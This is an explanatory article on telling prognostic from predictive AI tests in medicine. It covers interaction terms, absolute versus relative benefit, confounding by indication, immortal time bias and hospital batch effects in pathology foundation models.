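# Prognostic and predictive AI tests in medicine: what evidence shows that a test can choose a treatment

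## What a prognostic test and a predictive test each tell a doctor

Once a patient has a diagnosis, a prognostic test forecasts the patient's outcome under a given treatment, or under none, but does not show whether a different treatment would change it. A predictive test identifies patients who benefit more than others do from one treatment compared with an alternative. For example, surgery to remove a tumour cures some patients, while in others the cancer comes back. A prognostic test sorts these patients by their chance of relapse, and a predictive test sorts them by how much a particular drug would lower that chance.

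Developers now build both kinds of test with artificial intelligence, and the work is furthest along in cancer care. In an AI test, a trained model computes the result. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (Khan, Belhaj and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that use scans, tissue slides, molecular data and electronic health records. Some of these models start from features that people defined beforehand. Others use deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network finds its own features in the raw image. The output is usually a number, such as an estimated probability of relapse within five years, and developers often add a cut-off that turns the number into a label such as "high risk".

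A prognostic test and a predictive test can produce the same kind of score, so a doctor can't tell from the score which kind of test it is. Khan and colleagues complain that researchers frequently describe a model as predicting response to treatment when they have shown only that its score is associated with survival. The word "predictive" adds to the confusion because in machine learning it describes any model that forecasts something, which includes every prognostic test. Doctors and regulators use the word much more narrowly.

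### The definitions

The usual reference is BEST, a glossary of biomarkers (measurable characteristics of a patient or a disease) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish together. *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016) defines a prognostic biomarker as one that identifies how likely an event such as relapse or progression is in people who already have the condition. A predictive biomarker identifies people who are "more likely than similar individuals without the biomarker" to have a good or a bad effect from a treatment.

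Predictive markers can also identify patients likely to respond badly to a treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Predictive Biomarker* (2016) lists the gene variant HLA-B*5701, which marks HIV patients at risk of a severe skin reaction to the drug abacavir. It also lists the squamous type of lung cancer, because patients with it are likely to do worse on the chemotherapy drug pemetrexed than on other standard chemotherapies. The Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how abnormal a prostate cancer looks under the microscope, is a familiar prognostic marker. One marker can be both prognostic and predictive.

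In papers from 1994 and 2008, the biostatistician Gary Clark defined the two terms slightly differently. He defined a prognostic factor as any measurement associated with outcome in patients who have no therapy, or who have a standard therapy that nearly everyone receives. Including standard therapy is useful because few cancer patients today go wholly untreated, so in practice "prognosis" means prognosis on the usual care. He defined a predictive factor as any measurement associated with response, or lack of response, to a particular therapy. Taken on its own, that definition is looser than the BEST one. A test that separates good from bad outcomes among people who all took the drug would seem to satisfy it, even though the test may only be identifying patients who would have done well without the drug.

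### Why nobody can observe benefit in a single patient

A treatment's benefit to a patient is the difference between the patient's outcome with the treatment and the outcome the same patient would have had without it. Doctors can observe only one of these outcomes in each patient. The other, under the option the patient did not receive, is called the counterfactual outcome.

Suppose 30 of 100 patients who take a drug after surgery relapse, compared with 40 of 100 similar patients who don't take it. The simplest reading is that, of the 100 treated patients, 60 would have stayed well without the drug, 30 relapsed despite it, and 10 stayed well because of it. Nobody can identify those 10, because they look just like the other 60 who stayed well. The number may not even be 10, since a drug that prevented relapse in 15 patients and caused it in 5 others would give the same totals.

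Researchers have to estimate a treatment's benefit from groups. Among patients with the same test result, they compare those who had the treatment with those who did not. They can attribute the difference to the treatment if the two groups were alike to begin with, and random allocation makes them alike on average. When doctors and patients choose the treatment, the groups can differ in ways that affect the outcome, which statisticians call confounding.

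Developers can train a prognostic test on records of past patients that show the outcome, such as whether each patient relapsed within five years. They can then check the test's forecast for each patient. No record shows whether a patient benefited from a treatment, because no one can observe how the same patient would have done without it. Developers of a predictive test therefore have to estimate benefit by comparing groups of treated and untreated patients, both to train the model and to check the finished test. Prognostic tests are easier to make and verify, which probably explains a good part of why there are so many more of them.

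### Relative and absolute benefit

Cancer trials usually report a treatment's effect as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which an event, such as relapse, occurs among patients who have not yet had it. The hazard ratio is the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, so a hazard ratio of 0.75 for a drug means that patients on it relapse at three-quarters of the rate of patients without it. This is a relative measure of benefit, and it cannot be used to work out how common relapse is. The absolute benefit is the difference in the percentage of patients who have a bad outcome with and without the treatment, so it depends on how common that outcome is.

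Two invented examples show how much these measures can differ and what each kind of test can do. In the first, a drug cuts every patient's risk of relapse by a quarter, and a prognostic test separates high-risk from low-risk patients. In the second, all patients have the same risk without the drug, and a predictive test separates tumours that are sensitive to the drug from those that are resistant.

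| Group | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Relative reduction | Absolute benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 40% | 30% | a quarter | 10 points |
| Low-risk | 4% | 3% | a quarter | 1 point |
| Sensitive tumours | 20% | 10% | a half | 10 points |
| Resistant tumours | 20% | 20% | none | 0 points |

The test for high and low risk is purely prognostic because the drug reduces the risk of relapse by the same proportion in both groups. But a doctor would have to treat 10 high-risk patients to prevent one relapse, compared with 100 low-risk patients. Many people would therefore accept the drug's side effects if they were at high risk but not if they were at low risk.

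With the sensitive and resistant tumours, a prognostic test is no help because every patient has the same outlook without the drug. Only a predictive test can separate the patients whose risk the drug would halve from those who would not benefit. Kerr's (2023) lecture notes, *Notes on prognostic and predictive biomarkers*, include this case of a marker that is useful for selecting treatment although it is not prognostic.

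Doctors could not distinguish the two situations from a trial that did not group patients by test result. If each pair of groups were of equal size, relapses would fall by a quarter in both situations, from 22% to 16.5% among the high- and low-risk patients combined and from 20% to 15% among the sensitive and resistant ones.

### The interaction term

Statisticians put all this into one equation. For a test with two results, positive and negative, the standard model is

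log hazard = a·treatment + b·test + c·(treatment × test)

Here "treatment" is 1 for patients who receive the treatment and 0 for those who receive the comparator, and "test" is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. The model compares the hazard of every other group with that of test-negative patients on the comparator. Its coefficients are on a log scale, so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a hazard ratio.

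The coefficient b describes the test's prognostic value. Among patients on the comparator, those who test positive have e^b times the hazard of those who test negative. The treatment's hazard ratio is e^a in test-negative patients and e^(a+c) in test-positive patients. The coefficient c is the treatment-by-test interaction, and e^c is the hazard ratio in positive patients divided by the one in negative patients. If c is zero, the treatment has the same relative effect whatever the test result.

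For the sensitive and resistant tumours, with "sensitive" as the positive result, a and b are both zero and c is about −0.75, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.47 for the drug in sensitive tumours. For the high- and low-risk patients, b is about 2.5: high-risk patients who go without the drug relapse at more than twelve times the rate of low-risk ones. The interaction c is close to zero, though not exactly zero, because taking a quarter off the risk is not quite the same as taking a quarter off the hazard. (The hazard ratios come out at 0.70 for the high-risk group and 0.75 for the low-risk group.)

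The equation also explains a warning in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's BEST glossary that researchers generally cannot distinguish prognostic from predictive markers by studying only patients who received one particular therapy. In such a study "treatment" is 1 for everybody, so comparing positive with negative patients yields only the sum b + c. If positive patients relapse at half the rate of negative ones, they may have milder disease (b is negative, c is zero), or the drug may work better in them (b is zero, c is negative). The data fit both explanations equally well, and studying more patients on the same therapy will not show which is right.

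Studying a new therapy alone can also lead to the opposite error, missing a marker that predicts who benefits. In the working group's example, marker-positive and marker-negative patients survive equally long on the new therapy, so the marker looks useless. On the standard therapy, however, positive patients do worse. The marker indicates a poor prognosis and the new therapy cancels the disadvantage, so in the equation b is positive and c is negative by the same amount. Only positive patients gain from switching to the new therapy.

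Showing that a test is predictive takes patients with both test results on both treatments, usually in a randomised trial. The working group makes an exception when laboratory and early clinical evidence is so strong that investigators run the decisive trial in marker-positive patients alone, as they did with vemurafenib, a melanoma drug aimed at one specific mutation in the BRAF gene. Researchers often show only that the treatment had a statistically significant effect in positive patients and no significant effect in negative ones, which is weak evidence because the negative group may have been too small. Novacescu, Musta and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule to bladder cancer markers in *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*. They count a more impressive hazard ratio in the positive group as evidence of prediction only if an interaction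 test, planned in advance, is significant in a trial with enough patients. Detecting an interaction as large as the treatment's main effect takes roughly four times as many patients as detecting the main effect itself.

### When risk alone can guide treatment

A prognostic test can help doctors choose a treatment even when there is no interaction on the relative scale, meaning that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in everyone. Suppose randomised trials show that such a drug cuts relapses by about a quarter. It would then prevent about 10 relapses per 100 high-risk patients, whose risk is 40%, but only 1 per 100 low-risk patients, whose risk is 4%. If the drug also causes a harm about as bad as a relapse in 2% of patients, the high-risk group has a net benefit of 8 percentage points and the low-risk group a net harm of 1 point. The test therefore helps identify who should take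 the drug.

Statisticians call this risk modelling. *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials*, a simulation study, describes the method as using only prognostic factors and relying on the mathematical link between baseline risk and treatment effect. In *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect by risk modeling*, Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren applied it to 30,510 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs. They used six patient characteristics to model each person's risk of dying within 30 days. Mortality was 6.3% with the drug tPA and 7.3% with streptokinase, an average benefit of 1 percentage point. As a rough calculation, those averages imply that tPA multiplies the odds of death by about 0.85. If that ratio were the same for everyone, a patient with a 30% risk on streptokinase would gain about 3 points from tPA, and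 a patient with a 2% risk about 0.3.

Doctors already use stroke-risk scores to decide which patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, should have blood thinners. *Hemodynamic biomarkers in symptomatic intracranial atherosclerotic stenosis* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of tests for narrowed arteries in the brain, cites this example. A risk score can guide that decision because the drugs' average relative effect and safety are already established.

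The argument assumes that the relative effect is roughly constant, but sometimes it isn't. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a 2025 scoping review, covers 65 reports in which researchers modelled how treatment effects varied within randomised trials. The review classed the variation as credible and clinically important in 24. In eight reports the relative effect changed with risk. It was larger for high-risk patients in four and largest in the middle of the risk range in two. In the other two, the treatment benefited low-risk patients but may have harmed high-risk ones. In those two, a doctor who assumed a constant effect would have treated the wrong people. The investigators in these trials were looking for variation, so the proportions may not hold for trials in general, but they justify checking the assumption.

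The predicted risk also has to be accurate. A test can rank patients correctly and still overstate everyone's risk. Statisticians call the agreement between predicted and observed risk calibration. If a test reports a 40% risk for patients who in fact relapse 10% of the time, a treatment that prevents a quarter of relapses will lower their risk by 2.5 percentage points, not the 10 points expected from the test result. Khan and colleagues found that studies of AI in pancreatic cancer almost always report how well a model separates patients but rarely report calibration.

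A doctor cannot tell from a patient's high risk of a bad outcome which treatment would prevent it. Severe narrowing of an artery in the brain, for example, is an established sign of higher stroke risk. In a trial that Hu and colleagues cite, 14.7% of patients who received a stent (a mesh tube that holds the artery open) plus intensive drug treatment had a stroke or died within 30 days, against 5.8% on drug treatment alone. In another trial, doctors partially widened the artery with a balloon in selected patients with severe narrowing. Over a year, 4.4% of them had one of the bad outcomes the investigators counted, against 13.5% on drug treatment alone. Patients in both trials were at high risk, but the stent procedure harmed them and the balloon procedure helped.

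### Naming the scale and the comparator

Whether a test "interacts" with a treatment depends on whether the benefit is measured on a relative or an absolute scale. The drug removes a quarter of the risk in both the high-risk and the low-risk patients, so the interaction is zero on the relative scale. On the absolute scale, the drug lowers risk by 10 percentage points in the high-risk patients and by 1 point in the low-risk patients, so the interaction is 9 points.

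Whenever a treatment works and a test is prognostic, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales, relative or absolute. Let r be a group's risk without treatment and k·r its risk with treatment, so that the absolute benefit is (1 − k)·r. If k is the same in two groups with different r, the absolute benefits differ. If the absolute benefits are the same, k must differ. For example, a drug that lowered a 40% risk to 35% and a 10% risk to 5% would reduce both by 5 percentage points, but it would cut the first by an eighth and the second by half. *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale* gives a real example in which the treatment's relative effect was smaller in older patients, but its absolute effect was similar at all ages because older patients had a much higher baseline hazard.

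A developer who shows only that high-scoring patients gained more percentage points from an effective drug has therefore shown very little, because almost any decent prognostic test would give the same result. The statistician Frank Harrell, in *RCT Analyses With Covariate Adjustment*, prefers to look for variation in a treatment's effect on a scale where the effect could be the same for everyone even though the treatment works. The absolute scale doesn't meet that condition when patients' risks differ widely, since someone with a 4% risk cannot gain 10 percentage points. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a particular patient needs to know the gain in percentage points, so it is sensible to report the effect on both scales, as Hu and colleagues recommend.

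One type of interaction, in which a treatment helps patients with one test result and harms patients with the other, appears on any scale, including ratios and percentage points. Statisticians call this a qualitative interaction, and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group regards it as particularly useful for choosing treatment. In a quantitative interaction, both groups benefit but one benefits more. A test that finds such a difference is predictive but may not change which treatment patients get, because doctors would give the better treatment to everyone unless side effects or cost outweighed the smaller benefit.

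A claim that a test is predictive is also incomplete unless it names the treatments being compared. Suppose a second drug, like the first, halves the risk in the sensitive tumours and does nothing for the resistant ones. The test is then predictive for either drug compared with no drug, but useless for choosing between the two. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group therefore asks anyone who offers a marker for choosing among treatments to specify the treatments under comparison. In its lung cancer example, patients with squamous tumours should avoid pemetrexed because they are likely to do better on docetaxel, or on cisplatin with gemcitabine. That comparison does not show whether pemetrexed would be better for them than no chemotherapy.

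## How patient cohorts can make a risk test look like a treatment-selection test

Randomised trials with stored tissue are scarce, so most developers train and check AI tests on observational cohorts, in which doctors and patients chose the treatment. These cohorts work well enough for a prognostic test, because they record the outcome that the test has to forecast. They can mislead when developers use them to argue that a test identifies the patients a treatment helps, because a test that only forecasts risk can appear to do this even if the treatment has no effect on anyone.

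### Cohorts in which everyone had the same treatment

In some cohorts every patient had the same treatment, perhaps because it was standard where they were treated. Such a cohort has no comparison group, so it can't separate the test's prognostic value from its interaction with the treatment, however many patients and hospitals it includes.

Researchers sometimes use a comparison group from outside the study, such as patients from the years before the treatment came into use. They can then compare two treatments, but the two groups also had different scans, surgeons and supportive care.

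A single-treatment cohort can show more for one outcome, tumour shrinkage, because solid tumours rarely shrink on their own. If 100 patients with advanced cancer take a drug and 40 of their tumours shrink by an agreed amount, which oncologists call a response, the drug caused nearly all 40 responses. Likewise, if the drug shrinks 60% of test-positive tumours and 5% of test-negative ones, a difference in prognosis can't explain the gap, since hardly any tumours in either group would have shrunk without treatment.

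This is good evidence that the drug is active and that the test identifies the tumours it acts on. It doesn't show that the drug is better than another one, which might shrink the same tumours just as often. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* points out that precision oncology, in which doctors match drugs to a tumour's molecular features, frequently relies on single-arm trials, which have no concurrent control group.

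The argument also applies only to tumour shrinkage. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, and go longer without progression, whatever treatment they receive, so the original problem returns with those outcomes. It also returns with "disease control", which counts tumours that stay the same size. After surgery there is usually no tumour left to measure, so the argument can't be used for tests meant to guide treatment after an operation.

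### Doctors choose treatments for reasons tied to outcome

When a cohort does include both treated and untreated patients, their doctors had reasons for choosing who got the drug. They may have kept it for people fit enough to tolerate the side effects, or for those with the most dangerous tumours. Fitness and tumour stage also affect how long a patient lives, so the two groups would have fared differently even without the drug. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where the indication is the reason for treating.

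Confounding by indication can make a useless drug look good and, less obviously, make a risk test look like a predictive test. Suppose 2,000 patients have had surgery for a cancer, and some then took a drug that has no effect on anyone. Years later, a developer runs an AI test on the stored slides, and it labels half of the patients high-risk and half low-risk. Each half contains 500 fit and 500 frail patients, and frail patients die at twice the rate of fit ones.

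The doctors did not see the AI result, but they saw the stage and grade of each tumour, which largely agree with it. When a tumour looked dangerous, they recommended the drug to almost anyone who could tolerate it, so 400 fit patients and only 100 frail ones took it. When a tumour looked mild, they had no strong view, and 30% of both fit and frail patients took it.

| Test result | Patients | Risk of death | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
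|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 fit | 20% | 400 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| High | 500 frail | 40% | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| **High** | **All 1,000** | **30%** | **500** | **120 (24%)** | **500** | **180 (36%)** |
| Low | 500 fit | 10% | 150 | 15 | 350 | 35 |
| Low | 500 frail | 20% | 150 | 30 | 350 | 70 |
| **Low** | **All 1,000** | **15%** | **300** | **45 (15%)** | **700** | **105 (15%)** |

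If the records leave out fitness, the developer sees only the two rows of totals. The drug seems to lower deaths from 36% to 24% in high-risk patients and to do nothing in low-risk patients. An interaction test gives a p-value of about 0.016 when it compares odds of death and about 0.0015 when it compares percentage points. Most journals would accept either as statistically significant. The risk test is prognostic, since twice as many high-risk as low-risk patients die, but it doesn't help a doctor decide who should take the drug.

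A larger study would not correct the mistake. With 20,000 patients in the same proportions, the false benefit would still be 12 points, and the p-value would drop below one in a billion. A p-value measures how easily chance could produce a difference, but this difference was not due to chance.

The false interaction arises because the doctors chose patients for the drug more strictly in one test group than in the other. If they had also given the drug to 400 fit and 100 frail patients in the low-risk group, 12% of the treated patients there would have died, against 18% of the untreated. The drug would then seem to cut deaths by a third in both groups, and the developer would report an effective drug and a purely prognostic test. In practice, selection is likely to be uneven, because doctors weigh the case for treatment differently when a tumour looks dangerous than when it looks mild, and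 a good risk test separates these two kinds of tumour.

The error can also make the same useless drug look harmful. If doctors keep the drug for the sickest patients, the treated high-risk patients might be 100 fit and 400 frail people. Then 36% of them would die, against 24% of untreated high-risk patients. A drug that does benefit the high-risk group could look useless.

If the records had included fitness, the developer could have compared patients of similar fitness and found that 20% of fit high-risk patients died whether or not they took the drug. But records of fitness are often crude or missing, and doctors act on impressions that nobody writes down. Treatment records can also be too coarse. *Tree-Based Exploratory Identification of Predictive Biomarkers in Observational Data* (Krzykalla, Benner and Kopp-Schneider, 2022) gives the example of records that name a drug but not its dose.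 Two patients then count as having had the same treatment even though one of them, probably the fitter one, took more of the drug.

### Deaths before the treatment could start

Timing can distort a comparison even if doctors pick patients for treatment at random. Treatment rarely starts on the day of diagnosis, so anyone recorded as treated must have lived long enough to start. Epidemiologists call this waiting period immortal time. A patient who was due to have the drug but died while waiting is recorded as untreated. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups*, a simulation study with an application to colon cancer, explains that a trial avoids the problem by randomising patients at diagnosis, because the early deaths then fall about equally in both groups.

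When a prognostic test divides patients into risk groups, this bias produces a false interaction between risk group and treatment. Suppose doctors randomly choose 500 of 1,000 high-risk patients at diagnosis to receive another drug that has no effect. The drug can't be started for three months, and 10% of all 1,000 patients die in that time. Of the survivors, 20% die over the next two years. Among 1,000 low-risk patients, chosen for the drug in the same way, 2% die in the first three months and 10% of the survivors die over the next two years.

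| Test result | Group in the records | Patients | Deaths | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Treated | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| High | Untreated | 550 | 190 | 34.5% |
| Low | Treated | 490 | 49 | 10% |
| Low | Untreated | 510 | 69 | 13.5% |

In reality, 28% of high-risk patients and about 12% of low-risk patients died, whether or not the doctors had planned to give them the drug. In the records, however, the drug appears to lower deaths by 14.5 percentage points in the high-risk group and 3.5 points in the low-risk group, which are relative reductions of 42% and 26%. A prognostic test sorts patients by how likely they are to die early, so it also sorts them by how much this bias exaggerates the drug's benefit. The better the test forecasts early death, the more it will seem to predict who benefits from the drug.

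Leaving the waiting period out of the treated patients' follow-up doesn't remove this bias. In the example it would change nothing, because the 50 high-risk patients who died while waiting for the drug would still be in the untreated group. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* reaches the same conclusion in general and attributes the bias to a mismatch between when a patient enters the study and when researchers assign the patient to a group. Counting only patients alive at three months, and starting everyone's follow-up then, would give the right answer in this example. This works because every treated patient started the drug on the same day, which doesn't happen in a real hospital.

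The rules for who enters a study can introduce the same kind of error. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* describes a comparison between replacing one knee and replacing both in separate operations. The comparison included only patients who supplied follow-up data 12 months after surgery. If patients were less likely to reply after one of these treatments, and a factor such as poor general health affected both their replies and their recovery, the result is biased. A cancer cohort limited to patients who finished all their chemotherapy has a similar flaw, because the chemotherapy group alone excludes those who died or became too ill partway through.

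AI and genomic tests can add another delay. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* mentions both the wait for a test and the wait for a matched drug after the result. If the comparison patients never had to wait, patients who received the matched drug will appear to live longer. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer*, a review of drug studies in that disease, passes on questions that help readers spot the problem, including whether the researchers decided after follow-up began who counted as treated, and whether follow-up started at a different time after diagnosis in the two groups.

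### Patients who almost never get one of the treatments

Adjusting for differences between patients requires treated and untreated people who resemble each other, and sometimes there are none. Suppose that in the first example doctors had given the drug to all 500 fit high-risk patients and to none of the frail ones. Then 20% of the treated patients and 40% of the untreated patients would have died. Even perfect records of fitness would not have made adjustment possible, because there would have been no treated and untreated high-risk patients of similar fitness to compare. A model can still produce an estimate for these patients by extrapolating from others, and that estimate looks the same as one based on real comparisons.

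The missing condition is that every patient must have had some chance of getting each treatment. Krzykalla and colleagues call this positivity, and others call it overlap. Vollenweider, Schürch and colleagues note in *Learning Personalized Treatment Decisions in Precision Medicine* (2024) that overlap varies over the course of a cancer. Guidelines often strictly determine the first treatment, so similar patients get similar drugs. In later stages the choice depends more on the individual doctor, which improves overlap.

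Overlap gets harder to achieve as the number of measurements grows. If only age, stage and fitness are measured, most treated patients will have an untreated counterpart. But an AI test may draw on thousands of features of a slide. When a dataset has more features than patients, some combination of them will completely separate the treated from the untreated. Vollenweider and colleagues accept that the overlap condition basically never holds in such data, and they examine how much harm this does.

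### Which links between patient features and treatment do harm

To measure the harm, Vollenweider and colleagues needed cases where both the outcome under the treatment given and the counterfactual outcome under the other treatment are known. They used laboratory experiments from the DepMap project, in which scientists switched off genes or applied drugs in cancer cell lines. Cells of one line are genetically very similar, so scientists can try two treatments on the same line and observe both results. The researchers then simulated a doctor who assigned one of two treatments to each line. They could vary the doctor's choices from random, as in a randomised trial, to almost entirely determined by a chosen quantity.

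In one version, the doctor chose treatments based on a random mixture of 20 features, as someone who trusts a misleading study might. Treatment then depended almost entirely on the cell line's features and overlap nearly disappeared, but the models estimated the treatment effect almost as accurately. In other versions, the doctor followed the outcome under one of the treatments, or the difference between the two outcomes, and the estimates got steadily worse the more strictly the doctor did so. When treatment closely followed the difference, the models that estimated treatment effects chose the better treatment no more often than chance. A simple model that only copied the doctor's past choices did better, because this doctor was nearly always right.

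The cell-line experiments also showed why developers may not notice the problem. As the link between treatment and outcome grew stronger, the models predicted outcomes more accurately under the treatment each line had received, but less accurately under the other treatment. In a real cohort, developers can check predictions only for the treatment each patient received.

Doctors don't know a patient's outcome in advance, so the rigid end of the simulation is more extreme than clinical practice. But doctors do choose treatments by stage and fitness because these forecast outcomes, so most cancer cohorts fall in the harmful category. Vollenweider and colleagues call a measurement that doctors use to assign treatment a selective biomarker. In a good clinic, selective biomarkers are also predictive. The false 12-point benefit arises when a selective biomarker is only prognostic. One unrelated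 to the outcome, such as the day of the week a patient came in, does little harm.

Krzykalla and colleagues at first seem to have found the opposite. They studied a method called predMOB, which repeatedly splits patients into subgroups and searches for markers that change the treatment's effect. Its designers built it for randomised trials, and the simulation tested what happens when researchers apply it to cohorts. In the first part most of the simulated cohorts had 1,000 patients and ten yes/no markers. Seven of the markers influenced who got the treatment, and seven, four of them the same, usually influenced the outcome. The scenarios varied which markers were predictive:

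- none of them
- one that had no influence on who got the treatment
- one that influenced treatment but had no direct effect on the outcome
- one that influenced both
- two at once, either separately or only in combination

Further scenarios used weaker effects, correlated markers or 20 extra markers that did nothing.

When effects were large, the unadjusted search flagged no marker if all of them were merely prognostic. It usually found a strong predictive marker that had no influence on treatment, but missed a weaker one. With the 20 extra markers, it also flagged markers that were not predictive, and the more strongly a marker influenced the choice of treatment, the more predictive it looked. When effects were weak, a larger sample let the search find the true marker but also made every marker linked to treatment look predictive.

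The second part of the simulation, with two markers, measured the size of the error. Without adjustment, the estimated predictive effect was wrong whenever the marker was linked to who got the treatment, even if the marker had no prognostic effect, meaning that it made no difference to the outcome of untreated patients. The estimate was also wrong for a marker that was prognostic but not predictive. When a marker made treatment more likely, the method overstated its predictive effect if its prognostic and predictive effects pointed the same way, and understated it if they pointed in opposite directions. When the marker made treatment less likely, both errors reversed.

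This is a stronger claim than the one Vollenweider and colleagues make, and the method probably explains the difference. Within each subgroup, predMOB fits a single number, the treatment effect, and has no term for how well the subgroup does in general. If p is the share of the subgroup that had the treatment, the estimate works out as

effect = 2 × [p × (average outcome with treatment) − (1 − p) × (average outcome without treatment)]

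In a trial with equal arms, p is one half and the formula gives the plain difference between the two averages. In one simulated scenario, the marker made no difference to untreated patients, whose average outcome was 0. Treatment raised the average to 2.5 in marker-positive patients and to 0.5 in marker-negative patients, so the true predictive effect was 2. About 55% of the positive patients and 45% of the negative patients received the treatment. The formula then gives 2.75 for the positive patients and 0.45 for the negative patients, a predictive effect of 2.3.

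Subtracting the untreated average from the treated average within each marker group would have given the right answers, 2.5 and 0.5. So a link between a marker and treatment doesn't bias every analysis, but it can when a method assumes equal arms or when, as in the example of the fit and frail patients, something unrecorded affects both treatment and outcome. Krzykalla and colleagues got reliable results in every scenario by including the other markers in the model as covariates, while inverse propensity weighting sometimes hid the true marker. However, they had recorded every confounder, and they expect their adjustments to fail if one is missing.

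They also tried the method on real patients, using a German breast cancer study from the 1980s. The study enrolled 720 patients and compared chemotherapy with and without tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the effect of oestrogen on the tumour. Patients could accept random allocation or choose their treatment with their doctor, and about a third of those in the analysis had not been randomised. Without adjustment for covariates, predMOB ranked age and menopausal status as the most predictive features. Both differed noticeably between the patients who took tamoxifen and those who did not. When the researchers added covariates, the leading features became tumour grade and hormone receptors, the proteins through which hormones act on the tumour. A pooled analysis of randomised trials has since confirmed that tamoxifen's benefit depends on the oestrogen receptor.

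### How a slide reveals the hospital

An AI test that reads slides can pick up which hospital made them, a confounder that is harder for the analyst to see than age or menopausal status because nobody thought of it as an input. Laboratories cut tissue to different thicknesses, stain it for different lengths of time and use different scanners, and a neural network can detect these differences.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a network to name the hospital that submitted each slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that developers often use. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random slide from a given hospital above a random slide from elsewhere, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its average score ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancer types.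 A model that used patients' clinical details instead of their slides averaged 0.623, so most of the signal came from the image. Standard methods for evening out slide colours still left the network's average above 0.85.

The hospitals in that collection also differed in their patients' cancer stage in all six cancer types, and in most types they differed in the share of patients whose disease had progressed within three years. A model can therefore forecast outcomes partly by recognising hospitals. To test for this, Howard and colleagues compared the usual data split, in which slides from one hospital could appear in both the training and the test data, with a stricter split that kept each hospital's slides in only one of them. For three-year progression in squamous lung cancer, the AUROC fell from 0.589 with the usual split to 0.485 with the stricter one, which is no better than guessing.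 Of 56 features that the models could detect with the usual split, 20 were no longer detectable with the stricter one. Features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly remained detectable.

Developers have since moved to foundation models, large networks trained on up to millions of unlabelled slides, which others adapt to particular tasks. They hoped that training on such varied slides would make the models insensitive to differences between hospitals. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested this with lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. They trained classifiers to tell cancer from normal tissue, taking more and more of the cancer slides from one hospital and the normal slides from the other, until the two were completely separated. The test slides had the opposite arrangement. Accuracy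 fell from above 90% with balanced training data to below 50%, worse than guessing, with completely separated data, because the classifiers had learned to recognise the hospital.

Newer models have the same problem. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them, though some were much better than others. When the work appeared in a journal in June 2026, BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes behind it, reported that a slide's hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that the output can also change when a different machine scans the same specimen.

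Correcting for differences between hospitals helps only in part. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach tissue, a simple classifier correctly identified the hospital for 91% of slides, compared with 52% for always guessing the largest hospital. Subtracting each hospital's average from its slides' features lowered the classifier's accuracy to 71%. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) used six foundation models and four datasets to repeat the experiment of tying the diagnosis to the hospital. They also applied ComBat, a widely used method for removing differences between centres, which lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups and raised it in 14.

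The hospital matters for a treatment-selection test because treatment habits vary between hospitals. *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (2026), a study of chemotherapy after surgery, found clear differences between centres in who received the treatment and how patients fared. Centres can also differ in the drugs they use and the length of the course. Howard and colleagues mention that academic and community hospitals offer different treatments.

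In the first worked example, the high-risk group could instead be the patients of hospital A, where doctors reserve the drug for fit people, and the low-risk group the patients of hospital B, where fitness doesn't affect who gets it. The totals would be the same, so the drug would seem to save 12 patients in 100 at hospital A and none at hospital B. Training a model to find slides from patients who benefit from the drug would then reward it for recognising hospital A's stain. The model's output would be a label such as "likely to benefit", and neither the developer nor a doctor would see that the label identified a laboratory. None of the slide experiments above involved a treatment-selection model, so this last step is an inference, but each earlier step has direct evidence.

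Slide models can confuse a molecular marker with related biological features, as well as with differences between hospitals. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found that molecular markers in the usual training datasets are strongly correlated with one another and with clinical features. Models trained to detect one marker end up detecting the mixture, and their accuracy depends heavily on which of the related features a patient has. A model presented as a cheap substitute for a predictive molecular test may therefore be closer to a reading of tumour grade.

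Howard and colleagues recommend that developers always test a model on patients from hospitals that were not used to train it, and that they report how outcomes vary between hospitals. Using separate hospitals would probably expose a test that had learned to recognize a laboratory's stain, since another laboratory's stain would not have the same association. It would not expose a test that had learned to recognize stage and grade, because doctors at the new hospital also use those to choose treatments.

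## Adjusting cohort data statistically: the case of a breast cancer chemotherapy test

If the records contain the features that doctors used to choose a treatment, such as stage and grade, researchers can adjust for them. This is useful because randomised trials are expensive and sometimes unethical. Vollenweider and colleagues add that trial results may not carry over to the wider population. A trial can also take ten years to report, by which time doctors may prefer other drugs. Hospital records cover the treatments that doctors use now and many more patients, including the older and sicker people whom trials often exclude.

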